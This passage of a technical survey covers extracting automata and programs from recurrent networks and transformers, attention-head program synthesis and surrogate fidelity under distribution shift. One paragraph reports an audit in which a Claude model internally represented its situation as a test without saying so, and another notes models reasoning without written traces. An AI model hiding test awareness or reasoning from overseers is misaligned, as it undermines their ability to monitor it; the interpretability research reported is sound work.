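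*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof that the algorithm is correct. The proof assumes correct answers to equivalence queries, which nobody can ensure for a typical recurrent network because there are infinitely many strings to compare.

Weiss and colleagues therefore answer equivalence queries approximately. They divide the network's state space into cells, as Omlin and Giles did, but begin with a single cell and split it only when necessary. The algorithm follows the proposed automaton and the cells side by side, symbol by symbol. If it reaches a string on which the network and the automaton disagree, that string is a counterexample. It may also find two strings that lead to the same cell but to different states of the automaton. It then looks for a continuation after which the automaton gives different answers, and runs the network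 on both extended strings:

- If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, that string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the automaton.
- If the network agrees with the automaton on both, the cell contains states that behave differently later, so the algorithm splits the cell and starts the comparison again.

The algorithm accepts the automaton when the comparison ends without a conflict. This could happen too early because there are so few cells at the start. Weiss and colleagues therefore supply one accepted and one rejected string as possible counterexamples, and make the first split much finer than the later ones by cutting the space along ten dimensions.

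### Extraction times, sizes and fidelity

The table summarises their main results. Fidelity is agreement with the network on training strings and on random strings, except in the last row, which covers only training strings. For the ten-state languages, each row covers three networks.

| Language the networks learned | Extraction time | States in the automaton | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Tomita grammars | under 2 seconds each | 5 at most | not reported |
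| Random ten-state languages, 50 units per layer | 30 seconds (limit) | 11, 11, 155 | 99.8–99.9% |
| The same, 100 units per layer | 11 seconds on average | 11, 10, 11 | 99.9–100% |
| The same, 500 units per layer | 30 seconds (limit) | 10, 10, 10 | 99.9–100% |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between them | 400 seconds (limit) | 118 | at least 99.9% |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | 400 seconds (limit) | 441 | 100% |
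| Simple email addresses | 400 seconds (limit) | 134 | close to chance |

With two intervals per unit, Omlin and Giles's method did not finish on the ten-state languages within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states but could process almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

The results also depended on how counterexamples were found. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise strings of balanced parentheses, and compared their method with testing random strings. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep, so L* produced a series of automata that each handled one more level. In 400 seconds, their method reached eight levels for both networks, while random testing reached two for one and three for the other. Fidelity on the training strings was 99.98 percent with their method, and 87 and 94 percent with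 random testing. For one network, the extraction ran out of time soon afterwards, so a reader could easily mistake eight levels for the network's limit. For the other, the search then found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, and the next automaton no longer described balanced parentheses up to a fixed depth.

### Mistakes in networks with perfect scores

The network for email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. But the extraction showed that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which has an @ sign. The extraction found each of these in a few seconds, while random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

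The network for digits in order also had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed an automaton for exactly the intended language. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which lacks the digits 2 to 5. Stopping at the earlier automaton would have led to the false conclusion that the network had learned the language. The final automaton has 118 states because it also describes such mistakes.

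If the intended language is simple, a large automaton therefore suggests that the network has learned something else. But an automaton with 118 states is hard to read, so the individual counterexamples are probably more useful to someone trying to fix the network.

### What L* leaves open

L* deals with part of Kolen's objection. Every state in the final automaton differs from the others on some string that the network has processed, so a poor division of the state space can no longer add false states. Nearness in that space still guides the search for counterexamples, but it does not determine which states the automaton has.

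The algorithm can still make the opposite error, mapping two network states to one state of the automaton only because it has not tested the continuation that separates them. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the automaton and the cells can agree while both differ from the network. In one experiment, the algorithm accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The reported averages imply that this automaton matched the network on only about 79 percent of ten-symbol strings.

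A less obvious case occurs among the Tomita grammars. The network for the sixth grammar scored 99.94 percent on a set of validation strings, so it misclassified at least one of them. Yet the algorithm extracted the correct grammar and accepted it as equivalent to the network, although the two must differ slightly.

If a network behaved like Kolen's example, L* would keep finding continuations that separate its states, and the automaton would keep growing. Weiss and colleagues report that some extractions produced more than 30,000 states, which is why they set limits on time or size. Guaranteeing that the automaton matches the network on every string requires a full equivalence check, which is feasible only for some kinds of network.

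### Guarantees with a stated probability

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, aim for an automaton that is probably approximately correct. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it disagrees with the network on less than a share ε of strings drawn from a chosen distribution. They treat the network as a black box and answer each equivalence query by testing random strings. Mayr's thesis, which extends this work, gives the number of strings for the i-th equivalence query as

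rᵢ = (i ln 2 − ln δ) / ε, rounded up

With this many tests, an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of strings passes with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. The sample must grow because each new proposal is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck. The growth keeps the total risk to at most δ, since the individual risks are at most δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. If ε and δ are both 0.05, the first equivalence query needs 74 strings and the tenth needs 199.

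L* may never finish if no finite automaton matches the network, so Mayr limits the number of states and the length of the queries. If the algorithm reaches a limit, the last automaton has failed its final test, but the number of disagreements in that test still bounds its error. For example, with three disagreements in 199 strings, Mayr's formula bounds the error at 8.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. The formula is cautious, since an exact binomial calculation for a single sample gives just under 4 percent.

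In one experiment, Mayr extracted automata from a poorly trained network that misclassified 43 percent of test strings. Twenty extractions, each with a limit of ten states, produced six different automata with 11 to 13 states. All six matched the network on more than 95 percent of random strings, so the method can faithfully describe a network that has learned the wrong language. But, as with Bastani and colleagues' trees, details that change from one extraction to the next deserve little weight.

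The guarantee also covers only strings from the chosen distribution. Random strings of letters and parentheses rarely contain several levels of correct nesting, so an automaton that handles only two levels will pass most random tests. Random testing produced such an automaton for one of Weiss and colleagues' networks. It disagreed with the network on 13 percent of the training strings, many of which were deeply nested.

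In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) use a similar method to look for strings that the network accepts but a given requirement forbids. Finding such a string proves that the network violates the requirement, but finding none shows only that the network is probably close to satisfying it.

### Merging states

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) extract an automaton without equivalence queries. They run the network on a sample of strings and build a tree with one node for every prefix, so that "ab" gives nodes for the empty string, "a" and "ab". Each node stores whether the network accepts the prefix and the network's state after reading it. The tree matches the network on the sample but doesn't cover other strings. The algorithm then merges two nodes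 if both accept or both reject and their stored states point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99). Merging creates loops, which allow the automaton to process strings of any length.

With 300 strings of ten symbols, the method recovered the correct automaton for Tomita grammars 1 to 6 in all five runs. For grammar 7, it succeeded in three of five runs, and its average fidelity was 99.6 percent, compared with 57 percent for k-means clustering. The test strings had up to 50 symbols.

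Because this method merges states that are close together and currently give the same answer, Kolen's objection applies to it directly. Merrill and Tsilivis reply with a theorem about saturated networks, in which every state unit is at one of its two extreme values. Such a network has finitely many possible states, so it is a finite automaton. They prove that if a network with d state units is within a distance s of saturation, two states with a cosine similarity of at least 1 − κ belong to the same state of the saturated network whenever

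√κ < √2 (1/√d − s)

With 100 state units and κ equal to 0.01, s must be below about 0.03. Merrill and Tsilivis did not check this condition for their networks, because the method worked without it.

Merrill and Tsilivis found that longer training made extraction easier. A network trained on the sixth Tomita grammar had perfect accuracy after two passes through the training data and after 20, but extraction needed far fewer strings after 20. The number of merged states also tended to fall with further training on most grammars. They suggest that training may push networks towards saturation, so a network that has just reached perfect accuracy may be a worse candidate for extraction than one trained for longer.

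The method suits simple recurrent networks better than LSTMs, which are more complex and can count, so a finite automaton may only approximate them. All these experiments also used small alphabets. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents an algorithm for networks whose inputs are lists of real numbers, using a kind of automaton that can handle infinitely many symbols.

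### Transformers and language models

Transformers process all the symbols of a sequence together and have no single state that they update at each step. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore first builds a model with continuous states that imitates the transformer, then applies L* to that model. The extracted automaton can contain errors from both steps.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) uses an extended version of L* to extract Moore machines, which are automata that give an output after each symbol. The experiments showed that a transformer can score 100 percent on the usual measure, the share of sequences it handles correctly, and still have learned the wrong language. Transformers trained only on valid strings also failed to learn the "garbage" state, which an automaton enters once a string can no longer become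 valid.

Other researchers start with a known automaton and look for its states inside the network. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers learned to predict the next symbol in three languages defined by known automata. They reached 100 percent accuracy on two of the languages but never exceeded 98.3 percent on the third. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the automaton's state from the transformer's internal values, and the failure on the third language was even clearer in the classifier's results.

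*Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a large language model with a finite context (a limit on how much text it can take into account) is equivalent to a finite-state machine. The proof treats every possible context as a state, and each new token (a word or part of a word) replaces the oldest one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states, so the theorem does not provide a readable description of the model.

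A useful automaton has to treat many contexts as the same state. In *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (2023), Mayr, Yovine and colleagues extract probabilistic automata using a chosen rule for when two sets of next-symbol probabilities count as equivalent. A looser rule gives fewer states but hides more differences between contexts.

Another way to keep the automaton small is to describe a model's actions instead of its tokens. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds finite-state machines from records of language models carrying out multi-step tasks. The machines take milliseconds to build, and the researchers used them to predict an agent's next step and its failures, and to stop unpromising runs early. But the method uses only observed sequences, so a missing transition may mean either that the agent would never take that step or that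 it has not yet had a reason to.

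## Extracting programs from recurrent networks and transformers

A finite automaton needs a separate state for each thing it may have to remember. Suppose a network reads numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs the sum of the last two. An automaton for this task needs at least 100 states, one for each possible previous number, and a table of 10,000 entries to cover every combination of previous and current number. A program can do the same task with one line that adds the current number to the previous one. But there are far more possible programs than automata, so researchers use the network's internal values to narrow the search.

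### From a recurrent network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, describe a method called MIPS that produces short Python programs from small recurrent networks. It has four steps:

1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes on a task, and keep the smallest one found that makes no mistakes on a large test set.
2. Simplify the network's weights without changing what it computes.
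3. Replace the network's internal states with whole numbers or bits.
4. Find short formulas for the state update and the output, and put them in a Python loop.

The second step is possible because a network can store the same information in many equivalent ways. Suppose the state h is a list of numbers and the update is linear:

new h = Wh + Vx + b

Here x is the input, W and V are weight matrices, and b is a vector of constants. We can multiply every state by an invertible matrix A without changing the network's outputs if W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV, b becomes Ab, and the output function undoes the change. Training starts from random weights, so it ends at an arbitrary one of these equivalent networks. MIPS picks an A that makes the numbers in the state affect one another as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

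The effect on readability can be large. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add up the last five numbers it had read. Without simplification, MIPS produced a correct program with five variables and updates such as this one:

```
new b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
```

With simplification, the program simply stores the last five numbers and adds them:

```
new a = x,  new b = a,  new c = b,  new d = c,  new e = d
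output a + b + c + d + e
```

In the third step, MIPS looks for regular spacing among the states. Suppose a network with one state unit reaches only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 or 5. The value for k = 3 is missing because it never came up in the data. MIPS can then replace the state with the whole number k. With several state units, the states form a grid, usually a skewed one, and each state is represented by several whole numbers.

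States that store bits form clusters instead, four for two bits and eight for three. MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This growth may be why MIPS could handle the parity of the last three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) but not of the last four, since the network has to store as many bits as the parity covers.

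This step groups states by position, as do the methods that cut the state space into cells, so Kolen's objection applies in principle. False groupings are less of a concern here because the clusters are tight and a program counts as successful only if it solves the task without error.

The last step depends on the form the states have taken. If the updates are linear, MIPS fits the coefficients and rounds them. If the states are bits, it writes a logical formula and shortens it if possible. Otherwise, it searches combinations of basic operations until one fits.

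One of its programs adds two binary numbers, starting from the lowest digit. The network's states formed four clusters, which correspond to an output bit and a carry bit. In words, the program is:

```
start with carry = 0
for each pair of digits c and d:
    output 1 if an odd number of {c, d, carry} are 1, otherwise 0
    new carry = 1 if at least 2 of {c, d, carry} are 1, otherwise 0
```

The extracted program adds binary numbers by the method taught in schools, and its carry rule is an m-of-n rule. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof does not cover the network, which they only tested on samples.

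### Where MIPS fails

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Its success depended heavily on the kind of formula the task required:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Logical formula on bits | 15 | 10 |
| Other formulas, found by search | 27 | 5 |
| Not expected to be solvable | 2 | 0 |

Small changes to a task could determine whether MIPS solved it. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

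Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, the states were almost on a grid, but noise and nonlinearity caused a few to be assigned the wrong whole number. A person could often guess the formula from the resulting table, but the search requires a formula that fits every entry, so a few errors make it fail. Other networks used continuous states instead of discrete ones. For example, a network that outputs whichever number has appeared most often can keep a running balance as a continuous quantity, and rounding it to whole numbers destroys the information. MIPS failed on all three tasks of this type.

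The score of 32 out of 62 also comes from favourable conditions. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task on which no network reached perfect accuracy, and MIPS trains its own networks and keeps the smallest. Sixteen of the tasks needed only one state unit. Someone who wants to understand an existing network cannot choose its size, and a network larger than the task requires may store information less neatly.

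The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks from examples alone. MIPS solved 13 that it missed. Newer language models would probably miss fewer tasks, but a program written from examples describes the task without showing how a particular network performs it.

### Transformers as programs

MIPS failed on the most-frequent-symbol task, but the task has a very short solution in D-RASP, the dialect of RASP that Huang and colleagues translate transformers into. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a sequence, and its attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. Between the attention layers, a small feedforward network processes each position separately.

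D-RASP has an operation for each of these steps:

- select gives a score to each pair of positions;
- aggregate turns the scores into weights and takes the weighted average;
- an element-wise operation applies the same function at every position separately.

A final operation, project, turns the result into a score for each possible output symbol. Every program starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position's number. The symbol variable is a list with a 1 for the symbol that is present and a 0 for every other symbol. For the string "babcb", it looks like this:

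| | b | a | b | c | b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The average in the last column is each symbol's share of the string. The program for finding the most frequent symbol needs little more than this:

```
shares = aggregate the symbol lists, with equal weight for every position
scores = project the shares, so that each symbol's score rises with its share
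answer = the symbol with the highest score
```

Select is unnecessary here because equal scores give equal weights. An element-wise operation is also unnecessary, since the largest share already produces the highest score. If the task were to name a symbol only when it filled more than half of the string, an element-wise operation could compare each share with one half.

Copying a string makes more use of select. Suppose the transformer has read "dac" and a separator, has written "da", and must now write the next symbol. For each position, the extracted program first selects the position before it, so that every symbol is stored with its predecessor. It then selects the position whose stored predecessor matches the current symbol, "a", and copies the symbol there, "c". Researchers had already found this two-step pattern in language models and named it an induction head. The program works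 only if no symbol occurs twice in the string, because a repeated symbol would match several positions and the program would average their contents. For strings with repeated symbols, Huang and colleagues extracted more complicated programs that use longer runs of symbols.

Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. Averages give proportions, but the task requires counts, so the program compares the proportions with that of the marker at the start of the string, which occurs exactly once. If the opening brackets' share exceeds the closing brackets' share by less than four times the marker's share, fewer than four brackets are open, so another opening bracket may follow. The string may end when the two brackets' shares are equal.

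Reading this program also reveals a possible weakness. It uses only the proportions of the symbols, not their order, so it treats ")(" exactly like "()". This does no harm as long as every string is a valid beginning, but it predicts that the transformer would also treat the invalid string ")(" like "()". A fidelity score alone would not have suggested testing this.

### An exact translation, then pruning

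Huang and colleagues obtain these programs in two stages. The first is an exact translation, much like the one for ReLU networks. At the first layer, the list of numbers at each position is the sum of one part for the symbol and one for the position. A head multiplies two such lists to get a score, which therefore splits into four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term is a table that a person can inspect, such as one showing how strongly each symbol attends to each other symbol. The size of the program therefore does not depend on how many numbers the transformer stores at each position.

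Layer normalisation is an obstacle to this. At several points in a transformer, it subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. Because the divisor depends on the whole list, the sum no longer splits into separate parts. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant. They prove that if this leaves the transformer's behaviour unchanged, a D-RASP program exists that gives exactly the same outputs, and they show how to calculate it from the weights. In practice, the replacement is usually an approximation, and they discard models for which it fails. They cite earlier work in which researchers retrained language models to work without layer normalisation, with little loss in performance.

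The exact program is usually far too long to read. Every head produces a new version of each existing variable, so with four heads per layer, the two initial variables become 11 after one layer and 1,406 after four. Each head also needs a select operation for every pair of variables. For the most-frequent-symbol task, a one-layer transformer translates into 56 lines and a four-layer transformer into 16,201,616.

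The second stage removes whatever the transformer does not need for the task. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each part of the program and train the gates to shut off as many parts as possible while keeping the outputs close to the transformer's. They replace each removed part with a constant. To avoid writing out all the lines, they prune groups of lines first and expand only what remains. Then they try to replace each remaining table and function with a simple one from a library, such as "the two symbols are equal". For the most-frequent-symbol task, both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrink to three lines.

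Unlike earlier researchers who trained special transformers designed to convert into readable code, Huang and colleagues can start from an ordinary transformer.

### Which transformers became programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of 51 to 150 symbols. They expected to recover short programs only from transformers that still worked on the longer sequences, because a short program that solves a task usually works at any length.

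| Type of task | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The results fit the expectation, but the test design explains part of the pattern. They pruned and scored the programs on lengths up to 150, so if a transformer failed on long inputs, its program had to reproduce those failures. When they used only the training lengths, they could decompile some, but not all, of these transformers. The method can also fail on a transformer that generalises well, as it did for the five languages in the second row. For one of these, brackets nested up to three deep, the obstacle was layer normalisation, even though the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that no short program exists.

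"Decompiled" here means that at least one program reached the 90 percent threshold for faithfulness. How strict that is depends on the task. A program that finds the most frequent symbol has to match only one answer per string, while a program that copies the string has to match at every position. If a copied string has 50 symbols and errors are independent, matching 90 percent of whole strings requires matching 99.8 percent of individual symbols.

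Transformers trained from different random initial weights often yielded similar programs, which is some evidence that the programs reflect what the transformers learned rather than artifacts of the pruning.

### Programs for attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes attention heads in real language models one at a time, using programs written by another language model.

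For each head, they record its attention weights on simple children's stories. They summarize the strongest weights for Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, and ask it for a Python function that predicts the head's attention weights from the text alone. They run the function, show Claude where its predictions were best and worst, and ask for one revision. Producing 1,664 programs for four models cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

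They score a program by its overlap with the head:

overlap = sum of min(a, p) / sum of max(a, p)

Here a is the head's attention weight between two positions, p is the program's, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its weight to one word and 0.3 to another, while the program gives all of its weight to the first. The overlap is 0.7 / (1 + 0.3), or 54 percent. This is lower than the share of the head's weight that matches the program's, which is 70 percent.

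Hayes and colleagues then pool the programs and assign each head the one that fits it best, even if they had obtained it from another head. The average scores were:

| Model | Heads | Best program in the pool | Program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | 46% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 74% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | not reported |

The paper's appendix gives lower averages for the best programs, 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama. An overlap of 69 percent means that about 82 percent of the attention weight is in the right place, and an overlap of 79 percent means that about 88 percent is. Programs fitted the fourth model, BERT, less well. BERT's heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, which probably makes their patterns more complex.

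The last column shows that the language model was not very good at working out what individual heads do. For more than 95 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a program written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head. Much of the success therefore comes from having a large pool of programs to choose from.

Many of the heads are also easy to imitate, because they give most of their weight to the first token in the text. The programs from Hayes and colleagues clearly beat three baselines: a random token for each position, one random token for all positions, and equal weights. A baseline that always picks the first token would be harder to beat.

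### Putting the program into the network

A program can have a high overlap with a head and still miss what matters about it. Suppose a head gives 95 percent of its weight to the first token, which carries almost no information, and 5 percent to a name that the model's answer depends on. A program that always picks the first token has an overlap of 90 percent with this head but misses the name. Another program might misplace a fifth of the weight among unimportant words without harming the answer.

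Comparing final outputs has a different weakness, since a program can give the same answers as a network but reach them in another way.

A replacement test deals with both problems. Hayes and colleagues replace a head's attention weights with the program's while the model is running, then let the rest of the model continue. If the program leaves out something that later layers use, the model's predictions get worse. The four-part test for models of tabular data includes a similar intervention.

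They measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they replaced 25 percent of the heads, the average increase in perplexity was as low as 16 percent, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. Across pairs of heads and programs, higher overlap went with a smaller increase, so the overlap score is a useful guide, though it can mislead in individual cases.

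This result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers replaced the heads with the highest overlap first, so this quarter was the easiest to replace. They also measured perplexity on the same kind of stories they had used to write the programs.

In the first of two controls, they replaced heads with programs from the wrong category, such as a grammar-based program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. A bad program can therefore greatly damage the model's predictions, and the good programs avoid this.

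In the second and more revealing control, Hayes and colleagues deleted the heads in the same order instead of replacing them with programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than replacement did. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. They conclude that the first heads in the order contribute very little, because most of their attention goes to the first token. For these heads, a successful replacement is hardly evidence that the program is right, since deleting the head works equally well.

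The same problem affects their results on six multiple-choice tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Programs could replace 30 to 40 percent of the models' heads without a significant drop in accuracy. But deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were affected. Each test also used only 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, so a moderate drop could go unnoticed. The claim that programs can almost completely capture the role of 30 to 40 percent of heads is therefore too strong. A more convincing test would start by replacing the heads whose deletion does the most damage.

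The replacement is also partial, because the program determines which positions a head attends to, but the head's own weights still determine what information it takes from them.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) explain why such controls matter. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. Méloux and colleagues point out that several methods for explaining neural networks, including some based on interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Choosing the best of hundreds of programs for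 each head carries a similar risk, and running the whole procedure on an untrained model would measure that risk.

### Parts of language models and whole models

None of these three methods has produced a program for a whole language model. Huang and colleagues used transformers with up to four layers, each trained on a single task. Llama-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, and translating a model of that shape in the same way would produce more than 10³⁹ variables before pruning. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but it helps only if a short program remains at the end. Huang and colleagues think this is unlikely for a whole language model because its training data cover so many different things, from grammar to facts about the world. They find it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. The best evidence for this is the induction heads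 found in such models, which do the same thing as the extracted copying program.

Hayes and colleagues worked with language models, but only on the attention weights. Many attention heads still had an overlap below 60 percent, and the programs leave out the feedforward layers, which hold most of the parameters in a model like Llama-3B.

Some recent work on those layers reaches more optimistic conclusions. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most individual neurons (the hidden units of the feedforward layers) have an understandable job. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's output) had one main job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, but it used different tools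 and a different model. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A list of what each neuron does is not a program that can run in place of the model. It would also have to specify how the neurons combine to produce each output, and then pass a replacement test.

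Internal activity can also be translated into ordinary language instead of a program. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to rebuild the state from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the words must contain much of the information in the state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Each description also covers only a single state on a single input, whereas a rule or program covers every input, which allows a computer to check it.

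Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully. In December 2025, Smith and seven co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much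 better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only its outputs may miss more of what it is doing.

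## Testing the rules on inputs unlike the training data

A surrogate that matches a network on 99 percent of inputs can match it on a much smaller share once the inputs change. For example, a hospital may start using a network on younger patients, or a transformer may receive longer sequences than any in its training data. The inputs on which the network and the surrogate disagree may then become more common, even though neither model has changed.

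### How far disagreement can grow

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the old distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) calls the ratio q(x)/p(x) B-bounded when it never exceeds B, so that no input becomes more than B times as likely as before. Any group of inputs can then become at most B times as likely, including the group on which surrogate and network disagree. Therefore

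new disagreement ≤ B × old disagreement

If B is 30, a disagreement rate of 1 percent can rise to 30 percent. Suppose 1 percent of a hospital's patients are children, and the surrogate disagrees with the network on every child and agrees on every adult. In a second hospital, where 30 percent of patients are children, the two models disagree on 30 percent of cases.

The table in the first section contains another case that reaches the bound. The rule "y if x1 and x2" had 97.5 percent fidelity when x1 was true one time in ten, and 75 percent when x1 was always true. All the rule's errors occur when x1 is true, so making those inputs ten times as likely raised disagreement tenfold, from 2.5 to 25 percent. The bound describes the worst case, and fidelity would have improved if the errors had been on inputs that became rarer.

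The same factor applies to sampling. About 3,000 queries without a disagreement support a fidelity of 99.9 percent on the old distribution, but with B equal to 30 they support only 97 percent on the new one. Supporting 99 percent on the new distribution would take about 9,000 queries without a disagreement from the old distribution but only 299 from the new one, so it is much more efficient to test on the new inputs directly if any are available.

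B is also hard to know in practice, since a single input that becomes much more likely can make it huge. A weaker condition, which gives a weaker guarantee, limits only the average of the squared ratio under the old distribution, to some number V². The new disagreement is then at most the square root of the product of V² and the old disagreement, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If V² is 30 and the old disagreement is 1 percent, the limit is about 55 percent.

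If some new inputs could not occur under the old distribution, p(x) is zero for them and no B is large enough. The old fidelity score then gives no upper bound on how often the models disagree on those inputs.

### A perfect score on half of the square

The two-unit network from the section on reading weights shows how this can happen:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose a network answers yes exactly when x1 + x2 exceeds 1 and x2 exceeds 1/2, and that x1 is at most x2 in all the available data. If the two add up to more than 1, x2 must exceed 1/2 because it is at least as large as x1, so the second condition never matters. The shorter rule "yes if x1 + x2 exceeds 1" therefore has 100 percent fidelity on such data, and no number of further samples from the same source would reveal an error.

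Now suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, where both values run from 0 to 1. The short rule is wrong wherever x1 + x2 exceeds 1 and x2 is at most 1/2. These points form a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2), which covers one eighth of the square. At (0.9, 0.3), for example, the sum is 1.2, so the rule outputs yes, but f is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the network outputs no.

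The whole triangle lies in the half of the square where x1 is greater than x2, so the models disagree on a quarter of that half. The overall disagreement depends only on the share of inputs that come from there. It is 0 percent if none do, 12.5 percent if half do, and 25 percent if all do.

### Rules that the data cannot tell apart

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example in which a network outputs yes when x2 is at least zero, and a surrogate outputs yes when x1 is at least zero. If x1 and x2 always rise and fall together, the surrogate has perfect fidelity, although it uses an input that the network does not use. If the two inputs become independent and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50 percent.

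Both "x1 is at least zero" and "x2 is at least zero" fit the original data, so the choice between them depends on the extraction method or the person using it. Someone could therefore choose a surrogate that makes a biased model look fair.

Equally faithful surrogates can also differ in less contrived cases. Burger used LIME, which fits a simple surrogate around one input, to explain 250 predictions about people in census data. When Burger changed how LIME sampled the surrounding inputs, the surrogates' coefficients changed, but their fidelity on fresh inputs did not change as much.

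*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which classifiers that read features inside a network fail on shifted data. It attributes the failure to training data that did not constrain the representation enough to determine which features should carry over.

### Rules outside the training range

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, tested rules on real data of both kinds. They trained a network only on cases whose values lay in the middle of the range, and evolved a set of if-then rules to match its answers. They then measured the accuracy of both on new cases from the middle and on cases with extreme values. They do not report fidelity on the test data, but the accuracies limit what it can be. These are the results for diagnosing breast cancer when the middle 80 percent of the data served for training:

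| Cases | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 100% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| Extreme values | 75.9% | 90.9% | 15% to 33% |

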